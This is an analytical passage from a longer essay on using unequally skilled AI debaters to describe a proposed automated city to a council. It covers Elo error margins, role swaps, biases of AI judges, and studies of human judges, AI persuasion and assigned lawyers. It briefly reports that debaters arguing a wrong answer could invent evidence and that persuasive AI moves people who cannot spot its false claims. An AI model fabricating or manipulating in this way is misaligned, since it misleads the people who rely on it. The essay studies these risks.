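For two debaters who are nearly equal, the error is easy to work out by hand. After n independent judgements, the 95% margin on the win rate is about 0.98/√n. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points (more exactly, 400/(0.25 × ln 10), or 695 points for the whole scale). The margin on the gap is therefore

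±681/√n Elo points.

The last column of the table gives the approval of a neutral future if the advocate's true lead is as large as the margin.

| Independent judgements | 95% margin in Elo points | Approval of a neutral future |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±96 | 63% |
| 100 | ±68 | 60% |
| 582 | ±28 | 54% |
| 1,160 | ±20 | 53% |
| 4,640 | ±10 | 51% |

Each pair in the round-robin by Moniri and colleagues debated 50 times, and each match in the Swiss tournament had 582 debates. If the council runs 100 contests and each model wins 50, one could still be skilled enough to move approval from 50% to 60%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many judgements.

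Lopsided contests measure the rating gap less precisely. With 100 judgements and a win rate near 95%, the margin of error is about 156 points. Errors also build up along a chain of matches. If each match has a margin of 28 points, the total gap across four matches has a margin of about 56, even if the gaps add up exactly as Elo assumes.

The same thing happens when the council rates the advocate and the critic separately against a common opponent, because both ratings contain errors. The council would need about 2,320 judgements for each model to know the gap between the two ratings to within 20 points.

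These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the council has ten practice futures and collects ten verdicts on each. Verdicts on the same future will tend to agree, because one model may have a good argument about that future. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 100 verdicts give only as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows from 68 to 131 points. Adding futures would reduce the margin more than adding verdicts on each future. The bootstrap should also resample whole futures, since resampling single verdicts would understate the error.

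Choosing the pair with the closest ratings doesn't remove the error in those ratings. Ten advocates and ten critics make 100 possible pairs, and some will have almost identical ratings by luck. The council should test its chosen pair again on futures that weren't used to choose it.

### General ability is a poor guide

The council could avoid all this work by using existing ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The site collects so many votes that its margins of error are small. Engels and colleagues list Arena ratings for fourteen models, with 95% margins of 2 to 8 points.

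Arena ratings give some information about skill in debate. Moniri and colleagues ranked models by their results in debates, and the distance they report between that ranking and the Arena's means that the order differed for only 3 of the 36 pairs. But a similar order doesn't show that the gaps in skill are similar, and the council needs a pair with a gap close to zero.

Engels and colleagues offer a formula for the link between general ability and skill at a particular task. If g is a model's general rating, its skill at the task is

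- S₁ if g is at or below g₁,
- S₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,
- S₂ if g is at or above g₂.

Between the two thresholds, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Engels and colleagues fit a separate curve for each of the two roles in a game.

Praising and criticising could have different curves, so two models with the same general rating may not be evenly matched. Suppose α is 0.8 for praising and 0.4 for criticising, and the roles are balanced when both models have a general rating of 1,100. If both models were instead rated 1,300, the advocate would have an 80-point advantage, and a neutral future would get 61% approval.

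The paper's debate game does not supply these curves, because it sets debaters against a judge. The judge wins if it picks the correct answer, and otherwise the debaters win. Since the paper reports one win rate for each pair of debater and judge models, the same model apparently argued both sides.

In that game, judges with higher Arena ratings did better on questions about common misconceptions, story questions and logic puzzles, while debaters' performance stayed flat as their Arena ratings rose. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, performance was mostly flat for both. Engels and colleagues expected the flat result for debaters because when a better model argues both sides, the side with the wrong answer improves but so does its opponent. So the result gives a council no reason to think that a strong advocate would have no advantage over a weak critic.

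### Matching role by role

A single debating rating is closer to what the council needs than an Arena rating, but it still averages a model's skill at arguing for a future with its skill at arguing against one. The three invented models below all have the same overall rating.

| Model | Praising | Criticising | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 80 |

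If A praises a neutral city and B criticises it, A's praising rating is 100 points higher than B's criticising rating, and approval is 64%. If they swap roles, the advocate again leads by 100 points and approval is still 64%. When two models have equal overall ratings, the gap between advocate and critic is the same whichever model praises, but it may not be zero. B and C make a fair pair because B's praising rating equals C's criticising rating.

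The council should match the advocate's rating for praise to the critic's rating for criticism, and ignore how well either would do the other's job. This requires more data, because each model needs two ratings instead of one.

Even a perfect match by Elo rating only makes the two models equally persuasive, and they may persuade in different ways. When Moniri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, its most common answer was clarity or coherence. If the advocate persuades by finding facts and the critic by writing clearly, the evaluator will learn more about the city's benefits than about its faults.

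### The zero point

In an ordinary tournament, both debaters do the same job and swap answers, so they are equally skilled if each wins half the time. The council has no such test because praising and criticising are different jobs.

If average approval over fifty practice futures is 64%, either the futures are attractive or the advocates are more skilled than the critics. The council has to settle this by convention, such as counting the average practice future as neutral, and that convention determines which pairs count as matched.

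The choice of practice plans can reverse a verdict. Suppose one council practises on plans that a committee has already shortlisted, and another on plans drawn at random, which are 120 Elo points worse on average. Each council treats its own average plan as neutral, and then both judge the same city. If the first council's matched pair of models gives the city 46% approval, the second's will give it 63%, though neither council has made an arithmetic error. Each result shows how the city compares with that council's practice plans, which is useful for ranking plans but doesn't settle whether the city deserves approval.

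Khan et al. and Kenton et al. avoided this problem by using separate ratings for correct and wrong answers, because they could let those ratings include the advantage of being right. The council can't do this, because its purpose is to measure merit.

One way to set the zero point would be to have the models practise on choices between two futures. In one contest, the advocate argues for replacing plan X with plan Y, and in another it argues for replacing Y with X. The merit of the second proposal is the negative of the merit of the first, so the two always average to zero. This works only if the evaluator treats both directions alike. An evaluator that distrusts change would side with the critic in both contests, and its caution would show up in the fitted ratings as skill at criticising. A model's skill at comparing two plans might also differ from its skill at describing one.

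### Boosting the weaker model

If no two models have matching ratings, the council can try to close the gap. Best-of-N sampling is the most convenient method, because the council can raise N in small steps. In the matches that Khan and colleagues published, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, each doubling of GPT-3.5-Turbo's drafts from one to eight raised its rating by about 40 to 60 points. A model 100 points behind might therefore need about four times as many drafts.

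Other methods helped less than choosing from several drafts. Showing Claude 2.1 eight example debates raised its rating slightly, while choosing from eight drafts raised it far more. With 32 examples, its rating was lower than with none. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people improved it, but its rating stayed below Claude 2.0's. For the same number of model calls, revising a draft after criticism helped less than writing extra drafts.

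Khan and colleagues had the preference model pick the winning draft by showing it each one beside a dummy reply, which said only that the other answer was the best choice and the opponent was wrong. A drawback of choosing among extra drafts this way is that it favours text that sounds convincing when nobody answers it. Kenton and colleagues instead had the debater model compare its four drafts with one another, without a dummy reply.

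Generating more drafts also won't help if the critic never notices a fact. If it mentions the refused residents in one draft out of ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 drafts will mention them, but the preference model still has to choose that draft. The boosted critic may match the advocate's rating by writing better prose about minor faults.

### Handicapping the stronger model

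The council could instead handicap the better model by allowing it fewer drafts or fewer words, or by removing the private notes that debaters write before arguing. Khan and colleagues found that these notes considerably raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, so removing them should lower the better model's rating.

A handicap makes the contest fairer but leaves the evaluator less informed. In the earlier case, the advocate finds ten of the city's twelve benefits and the critic finds three of its twelve faults. If the council restrains the advocate until it also mentions only three, the descriptions are balanced, but the evaluator reads 6 of the 24 relevant facts instead of 13. If the council instead improves the critic until it finds ten faults, the evaluator reads 20. Boosting the weaker model is therefore better whenever it brings in new facts, and handicapping is easier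 to defend when the stronger model's lead is mostly style.

A third option is to leave both texts alone and correct the result. If approval is 64% and the advocate is 100 points better, the formula puts the city's merit at zero and the corrected approval at 50%. The evaluator still reads everything that both models found. However, any error in the measured gap carries over into the correction. If the gap was measured from 100 judgements, the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The correction also has the zero-point problem, and it assumes that merit and skill add.

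### When equal ratings are not an even match

Two models that are evenly matched under one judge may not be under another. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates between GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts and Claude 2.1 with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 49.7% of the debates when Claude 2.1 judged and 52.7% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, but only 42.3%, a deficit of 54 Elo points, when GPT-4-Turbo judged.

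Best-of-N makes this worse, because the selected drafts depend on the preference model. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo chose the drafts. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth when GPT-4-Turbo also judged, but seventh and eighth with the other two judges. Khan and colleagues think the mismatch between preference model and judge explains the drop.

Moniri and colleagues checked their results with a second judge, Llama-3-70b, in the matches between Llama-2-13b and the eight other models. It picked the same winner as GPT-4 in every match except the one against Mixtral. A different judge is therefore more likely to change the result of a close match than to overturn a large lead. The council is looking for close matches, so it has to collect its ratings from the evaluator it will use.

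Matching by Elo rating also requires keeping the prompts fixed. Khan and colleagues found that some wording changes that helped Claude 2 did not help GPT-4-Turbo. A rating applies to a model with a particular prompt, so rewording the advocate's prompt after the models are rated could undo the match.

Two debaters with equal ratings may not be equally matched against each other, because a rating summarises results against the whole pool and can be wrong for a particular pair, as in the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues. Khan and colleagues got the same rankings from Elo and TrueSkill, another rating system, but TrueSkill also gives each player a single skill level, so it could have the same problem.

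A round-robin makes such cases easier to find. With nine models there are 84 groups of three, and the members of every group have all met one another. In the Swiss tournament, this was true of only 9 of the 1,140 groups. A council that uses Swiss pairing should therefore add a long direct contest between its chosen advocate and critic over new practice futures. If average approval in that contest is far from what their ratings predict, the council should trust the contest over the ratings.

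## Swapping roles and averaging

Finding two equally persuasive models can take thousands of practice verdicts. The council could instead accept an unequal pair and run the comparison twice. In the first run, the vendor's model praises the automated city and the council's older model criticises it. In the second, they swap roles. The more persuasive model argues once for the city and once against it, so the average of the two approvals should depend much less on which model is more persuasive.

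### Four different swaps

Researchers use the word "swap" for several operations, and each corrects a different bias.

| What the council exchanges | Bias it addresses | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The models' roles | One model persuades better than the other | Writing and reading |
| The speaking order | The last speaker can answer an opponent who can't reply | Writing and reading |
| The order of the finished texts | The evaluator favours the text in a certain position | Reading only |
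| The labels on the two sides | The evaluator favours a name such as "A" or "B" | Reading only |

Speaking order matters only if one model sees the other's text before it writes. When Carro and colleagues had models take turns, the second speech replied to the first, so they couldn't reorder the finished speeches. Instead, they alternated which model went first.

Their turn-taking debates also show how a role swap can fail. One model chose a side and the other argued the opposite side, then they debated again with the second model choosing. If the two models preferred opposite sides, each argued the same side both times. The council should therefore assign the roles itself.

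The evidence on whether having the last word helps is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that it did. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had models judge debates between people on debate.org. They balanced the sample so that the site's voters had favoured the last speaker in half the debates. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 still picked the last speaker in about 64% of its verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debaters taking turns and writing simultaneously. These findings are compatible, because a bias towards the last speaker leaves accuracy unchanged if it helps the correct side as often as the wrong one.

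Labels can matter too. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the label B over A, and −1 over 1. On the site's original mix of debates, labelling the sides 1 and −1 instead of A and B lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 82% to 72%. When Khan and colleagues swapped a transcript, they changed the answers' letters, the debaters' names and the order of the arguments together. Changing all three can cancel the combined bias, but it can't show which of them caused it.

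None of the four swaps removes an evaluator's general tendency to agree. After Liu and colleagues shuffled both labels and positions, GPT-3.5 still favoured the side arguing for the motion. An evaluator with this tendency would favour the advocate in every run, whichever model played it. The council could reverse the question and ask whether to reject the city, but a weak evaluator might handle that badly. When Liu and colleagues asked for the loser of a debate instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 38%, worse than guessing, while GPT-4's fell only from 84% to 81%.

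### How much the reading order matters

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers, each in both orders. The paper counts a judgement as inconsistent if it does not reverse when the order is reversed. The rate of inconsistent judgements was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

Models also differ in which position they favour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), there were 21 questions out of 29 on which GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first response. For GPT-4.1-mini there were 17, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the second response. The council therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to test its own evaluator.

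According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. This fits the Elo formula, in which a fixed number of points changes approval most when approval is near 50%.

Reading in both orders lets the council measure the bias as well as cancel it. Suppose approval is x Elo points without bias, and the text read first gains b points. Approval is then x + b when the favourable text comes first and x − b when it comes second. The average is x, and half the difference is b. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a judge whose only bias is a constant preference for one position, and shows that reading in only one order can't separate this bias from a real preference.

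Averaging can hide the fact that an evaluator is useless. One that always chose the first text would approve the city in one order and reject it in the other, and so average 50%. An evaluator that found the two cases equally strong would also average 50%. Comparing results from the two orders distinguishes these evaluators. Zhang and colleagues also let judges declare a tie, because forced choices don't show how often a judge is undecided. An evaluator that approves 60% of the time when forced to choose might, if allowed to declare a tie, approve 30% of the time, reject 20% and be undecided the other 50%.

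Even an evaluator that reads one description at a time can have a position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that scored a single text by choosing from a list of options and found that the order of the options affected their choices. The council should alternate whether "approve" or "reject" comes first on the evaluator's form.

Khan and colleagues judged every transcript in both orders, which doubled the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is enough. Their judges often had a position bias, but using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variance.

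The two groups tested slightly different things. Kenton and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always listed the correct answer first. A judge that favoured the first answer would then have looked more accurate than it was, so that design needed the second order. To test both orders themselves, Kenton and colleagues generated new debates instead of reversing the answer order in the old ones.

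Randomising the order works over many questions because the bias averages out, but the council has only one city. If the first text gets a 60-point bonus, a single reading of a neutral city gives 59% or 41% approval, depending on which text happens to come first. Averaging many readings in random order would solve this, as would averaging an equal number in each order.

### What a role swap cancels

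Write M for the city's merit, P₁ and C₁ for model 1's skill at praising and criticising, and P₂ and C₂ for model 2's. If skill and merit simply add, approval in Elo points is

- M + P₁ − C₂ when model 1 praises and model 2 criticises,
- M + P₂ − C₁ when they exchange roles.

The average is

M + (P₁ + P₂)/2 − (C₁ + C₂)/2.

Any skill that a model has equally in both roles raises approval in one run and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so it cancels out in the average. An evaluator's preference for one model's family also cancels out if it is equally strong in both roles. The average then reflects the city's merit plus the difference between the two models' average skill at praising and their average skill at criticising. A single model, or a pair taken together, can be better at one role than the other.

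Suppose the city's merit is zero and the models have these skills:

| | Praising | Criticising |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +150 | +50 |
| Model 2 | −50 | −150 |

When model 1 praises, approval is 150 − (−150) = +300 points, or 85%. When model 2 praises, it is −50 − 50 = −100 points, or 36%. The average is +100 points, or 64%, although equally skilled praise and criticism would have given 50%. Swapping roles and averaging removes the effect of model 1 being 200 points better in both roles, but not the effect of both models being 100 points better at praising than at criticising.

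The two runs produce four texts, so the council can also pair each model's praise with its own criticism. Under the formula, these self-play pairings give M + P₁ − C₁ and M + P₂ − C₂, and their average equals the role-swap average. In the example, both self-play pairings give 64%. So a role swap is no better at removing the leftover than running each model against itself and averaging the results.

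The extra pairings are still useful because they test the formula without any new writing. If the role swap averages +100 points and the self-play pairings average +20, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the effects of the texts don't simply add. Perhaps one critique answers one advocate's main argument particularly well. The test works only if the models wrote without seeing each other's texts.

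### Averaging log-odds or probabilities

The average above is in Elo points, a form of log-odds. Averaging the percentages directly gives a different result. The table shows a future that would get 60% approval from equally skilled describers. It assumes that one model is better than the other by the same amount in both roles and that there is no leftover.

| Skill gap in points | Better model praises | Better model criticises | Mean of the percentages | Mean in log-odds |
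|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 83% | 32% | 57% | 60% |
| 400 | 94% | 13% | 53% | 60% |

With no leftover, the mean of the percentages is always on the correct side of 50%. But the mean moves towards 50% as the gap grows, because approval has less room to rise near 100%. With a 400-point gap, a future that deserves 60% approval averages about 53%, so the council would need far more verdicts to confidently distinguish it from a neutral future than if it averaged 60%.

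The same shrinkage may affect the tournament ratings. Khan and colleagues and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* both had debaters swap answers and averaged their win rates as percentages. Suppose one debater is rated 200 points above another, and each performs 200 points worse when arguing for the wrong answer. The better debater wins 91% of debates when it argues for the correct answer and 50% when it argues for the wrong one. Its average is about 70%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 150 points.

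However, if the evaluator approves the city in all 20 readings of one run, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a verdict to each side, so that 20 approvals and no rejections become 20.5 and 0.5, or 645 points. But the figure then depends on the number of readings, and 100 approvals out of 100 would become 921 points. If approval in the other run is 36%, the average is 83% with the first figure and 91% with the second. When a result is this lopsided, the gap in skill is too large for the swap to correct precisely, and the council should find two models closer in skill.

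### What the difference between the runs shows

The average of the two runs estimates the city's merit plus the leftover, and half the difference between them estimates the skill gap. In the example, the runs differ by 400 points, so the estimated gap is 200 points. The skill gap is the difference between the models' overall skills, meaning each model's average skill across the two roles. The estimate doesn't depend on the city's merit or on where the council sets the zero point for praising and criticising.

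With 100 independent verdicts in each run and approvals near 50%, the 95% margin is about 48 points for both this gap and the average. More verdicts on the same four texts reduce the margin, but they measure only those texts. A model might write a much better critique on its next attempt, so the council should collect several drafts from each model in each role.

The difference can't show whether the better model's advantage lies in one role or both. A gap of 200 points could mean that model 1 is 200 points better in both roles, or 400 points better at praising and no better at criticising.

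If the two runs fall on opposite sides of 50%, as 85% and 36% do, the verdict depends on which model writes which text. The council might therefore approve a city only if it gets a majority in both runs. This rule protects against the skill gap but not the leftover. With a leftover of +100 and a gap of 50, a neutral city gets +150 points in one run and +50 in the other, so it passes both times, with 70% and 57%.

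### When the swap misleads

A weak model may contribute almost nothing in one of the roles. Suppose the city's worst fault is its confidential list of refused residents, and only the stronger model finds it. The stronger model's critique lowers approval by 200 points, and the weaker model's critique has no effect. Praise is easier, so the stronger model's praise raises approval by 150 points and the weaker model's praise raises it by 100. If the city would otherwise be neutral, approval is 70% when the stronger model praises and the weaker one criticises, and 36% when they swap roles. The log-odds average is 54%. If both models were as good as the stronger one, approval would be 43%.

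Half of the average comes from a run in which nobody mentioned the list. After a swap, the council should therefore compare the two critiques before averaging. If one correctly identifies a serious fault that the other omits, the council should tell both models about it and repeat the comparison.

A different error arises when the evaluator remembers the first run. A person who has read about the refused residents will still know about them in the second run, even if the new critic leaves them out. In the example with approvals of 85% and 36%, suppose half of the first run's effect carries over into the second. If the 85% run comes first, the second run gives +50 points instead of −100, and the average rises from 64% to 73%. If the 36% run comes first, the average falls to 61%. Memory also makes the skill gap look smaller than it is.

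Khan and colleagues dealt with this problem by never giving their human judges two questions about the same story, which left only 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. The council could use a separate group of people for each run, although differences between the groups would add noise.

The skill gap may also depend on which future the models are debating. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. Suppose this gives each model a 60-point bonus. If model 1 likes the city and model 2 dislikes it, both get the bonus in one run, where it cancels out, and neither gets it in the other. If both models like the city, whichever one argues for it gets the bonus, so a neutral city averages 59% across the two runs. Swapping therefore works better with models that disagree about the city.

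A gap measured on one city may not apply to another, for the same reason. If the council swaps roles for one plan and finds a gap of 200 points, it shouldn't subtract 200 points from single runs on all the other plans.

### Ranking several futures

A constant leftover doesn't change the order of several plans, just as when a single model plays both roles. Here the same leftover of +100 points applies to three plans for the city.

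| Plan | Merit | Approval with equally skilled describers | Approval after the role swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | 54% | 68% |
| B | −40 | 44% | 59% |
| C | −120 | 33% | 47% |

The ranking is correct, but the council would wrongly conclude that B deserves a majority. The mistake does no harm if the council has to choose one of the three.

Ranking plans doesn't require a swap if the skill gap is constant, because a fixed advocate and a fixed critic then shift every plan's score by the same amount. If the gap varies from plan to plan, for example when model 1 argues better about transport than about policing, the swap helps because it cancels each plan's gap separately.

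Averaging percentages can also do the most damage here. Suppose one plan has a merit of 70 points and a skill gap of 400, while another has a merit of 50 points and no gap. Averaging the percentages gives 53% for the first plan and 57% for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. Averaging in log-odds gives 60% and 57%.

No method of averaging protects the ranking if the leftover varies between plans. For example, if it is zero for plan A, whose faults are obvious, and +100 for plan B, whose faults are hidden, A gets 54% and B overtakes it with 59%. The swap would then favour plans whose faults are hard to find.

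## Human evaluators and questions without a correct answer

In the story debates, the advantage of being right could offset a skill gap of roughly 200 Elo points. Neither side has that advantage in a dispute about a future, because there is no correct answer. Even a small skill gap can therefore decide the verdict, unless something else makes the worse side harder to argue.

Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up details of the story to support it, and a judge who had never read the story could not tell.

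### What could replace the correct answer

Part of the dispute about the automated city is factual. The advocate might forecast that a car will arrive within three minutes, and the critic that the system will refuse rides to four thousand residents. The council can run a trial in one district, look at a city that already has the system, or check how each model's earlier forecasts turned out. A model that makes a false forecast then risks being caught, as a debater did when it misquoted the story.

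However, the council has to vote before most forecasts about a city can be checked. A model's record of predicting waiting times a year ahead is also weak evidence of whether it can predict how people will treat the police in twenty years. Even with a correct forecast, the council has to judge whether the outcome is acceptable.

The evaluator's own preferences could also limit persuasion. If most council members would reject any city that kept a secret list of refused residents, the critic only needs to mention the list, and even a very skilled advocate will struggle. The council could look for such preferences before anyone reads the descriptions, by asking members about a secret list on different days, in different words and after arguments on each side, and seeing which answers stay the same.

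AI judges can have preferences this stable. In the debates about moral dilemmas, the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever model argued for it. But a prejudice can be as stable as a considered value, and it makes a judge hard to persuade with good arguments as well as bad ones.

Some choices can't be settled by the facts or by the evaluators' existing values. Suppose both models agree that the system will save thirty lives a year and refuse rides to four thousand people, and the council members have no settled view about how to weigh the lives saved against the rides refused. Neither model has to defend anything false or unwelcome, so neither is at a disadvantage.

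A debate between the same two models can therefore lead the council to the wrong verdict even when it gets the facts right. Suppose the advocate leads the critic by 100 points, and defending a false claim that the council can check lowers its rating by 150 points. When the advocate makes such a claim, the critic leads by 50 points and wins 57% of the time. When they argue about how to weigh the lives against the refusals, the advocate keeps its full lead and wins 64% of the time.

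### People as judges of factual debates

Most of the debates described so far had AI judges. The human experiments are encouraging, but they concern questions with known answers.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 story questions. They chose the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy in debates.

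The judges also stated how confident they were, from 5% to 95%. In debates, they were right more often than their confidence implied, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident about the same transcripts. In debates where the judge asked no questions, counting only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

A council could likewise give less weight to hesitant verdicts. But researchers can check whether a judge's confidence is justified only if they have correct answers to compare it with, and the city has none. A more skilled advocate could make council members both more favourable to its side and more confident, in which case giving less weight to hesitant verdicts would not protect against a skill gap.

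Pooling the verdicts of up to six judges, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling mainly cancelled the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Pooling the council's verdicts could cancel only the members' individual mistakes, because they would all read the same two descriptions.

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues included 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. Each chose an answer, read the arguments and chose again.

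| What participants did between their first and last answers | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

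Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. People could fairly easily get 53 right by guessing, and this group started well below half, so some of the improvement may be guesses moving back towards 50%.

Voting helped more than post-debate discussion, which added almost nothing. When the researchers combined participants' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

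AI judges weaker than the debaters gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results differ from those for people partly because most of the models already knew far more of the answers than the participants did, so they had less room to improve.

The researchers also gave some AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate slightly strengthened whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one.

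Neither group of researchers varied the skill gap between debaters when humans judged the debates, because copies of the same model argued both sides. Khan and colleagues found that people were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models, but both sides were weaker in those debates.

A direct test would use one future, a stronger and a weaker advocate, and a stronger and a weaker critic. Each person would read one of the four possible pairs of descriptions and give a verdict. If the city is neutral and the stronger models lead the weaker ones by 100 points in both roles, the Elo formula predicts 64% approval with the stronger advocate and weaker critic, and 36% with the reverse. Fifty people in each of these two groups would usually be enough to detect that difference. Comparing the other two groups, one with both stronger models and one with both weaker models, would show whether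 the city's merit depends on how well the two sides argue.

### How far a better persuader moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing persuaders of unequal skill on contested political questions, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

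The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Extra points that AI gained |
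|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A shift of a few points on an agreement scale can change many verdicts. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of people. On the Elo scale, 48% is about 100 points above 34% and about 190 above 24%. These gaps are about as large as the large ones in the debate tournament, but they cover only people who started out opposed.

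In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence. So the better persuader also had a larger effect on what people did with real money, though the sums were small.

The AI models' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

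This supports giving the advocate and critic the same word limit, although one model may still choose better claims or fit more of them into the same space.

The findings on accuracy give less reason to hope that facts will restrain a persuasive advocate. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also had almost no sense of which partners told them false things. The correlation between a partner's share of inaccurate claims and the participant's feeling that the partner had lied was 0.05. The honest side therefore gains an advantage from checkable claims only if someone checks them.

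AI's advantage over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

Time weakened the effects much more. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same proposals again. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A council that waited several months before voting would probably be less influenced by the better writer, but most of the weaker writer's influence would also have faded, and the council might have lost most of what it had learned from either.

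These experiments are closer to using one description than two, because each participant heard one persuader and nobody argued the other side. They also compared AI models with people, and the two differed in how quickly and at what length they argued far more than two models would. The experiments show that unequal persuaders can move people by different amounts on questions with no agreed answer, but not how much of that difference would remain if participants also heard a reply.

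Hackenburg and colleagues also consider contests in which both sides use the best available AI. The companies that build the models could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For the council, such a decision would have the same effect as using a model that praises more readily than it criticises.

### Better and worse lawyers

Opposing lawyers in court have long been unequal in skill, but clients usually choose their lawyers, so a lawyer's good record may reflect good cases rather than skill. Some studies avoid this problem by using defendants whose lawyers were assigned at random or nearly so.

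*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied 3,157 people charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. The court assigned every fifth defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. The others got private lawyers appointed by judges and paid by the county. The public defenders earned a salary and worked in teams of two with investigators. The appointed lawyers received a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial.

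Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. Of those first assigned to public defenders, 59% had one at the formal arraignment, compared with 16% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the two groups by their original assignment and divided the difference in outcomes by the 44-point difference in representation. The rates of life sentences in the two groups differed by 6.7 percentage points, which implies that having a public defender changed the rate by about 15 points. Adjusting for the defendants' records and charges raised the estimate to 16 points.

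The table gives the adjusted estimates, with each difference converted to Elo points. The conversion is rough, because some defendants in the comparison group also ended up with a public defender.

| Outcome | Appointed lawyer | Public defender | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of at least one charge | 80.1% | 76.4% | 38, could be chance |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 45.5% | 77 |
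| Life sentence | 26.2% | 10.1% | 200 |

Murder convictions were 19% lower than for the appointed lawyers' clients, life sentences were 62% lower and expected time in prison was 24% lower. The murder conviction result is the least certain because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The difference in representation thus hardly changed whether a defendant was found guilty of something, but it greatly changed how severe the punishment was. Similarly, a council's two writers might barely affect whether it believes the system logs journeys but strongly affect whether it approves of the city.

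However, much of this effect may have arisen before any judge or jury compared the two sides' arguments. The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders persuaded more clients to admit lesser charges and so avoid a murder conviction. The critic of the city can't similarly negotiate a smaller police system with the advocate.

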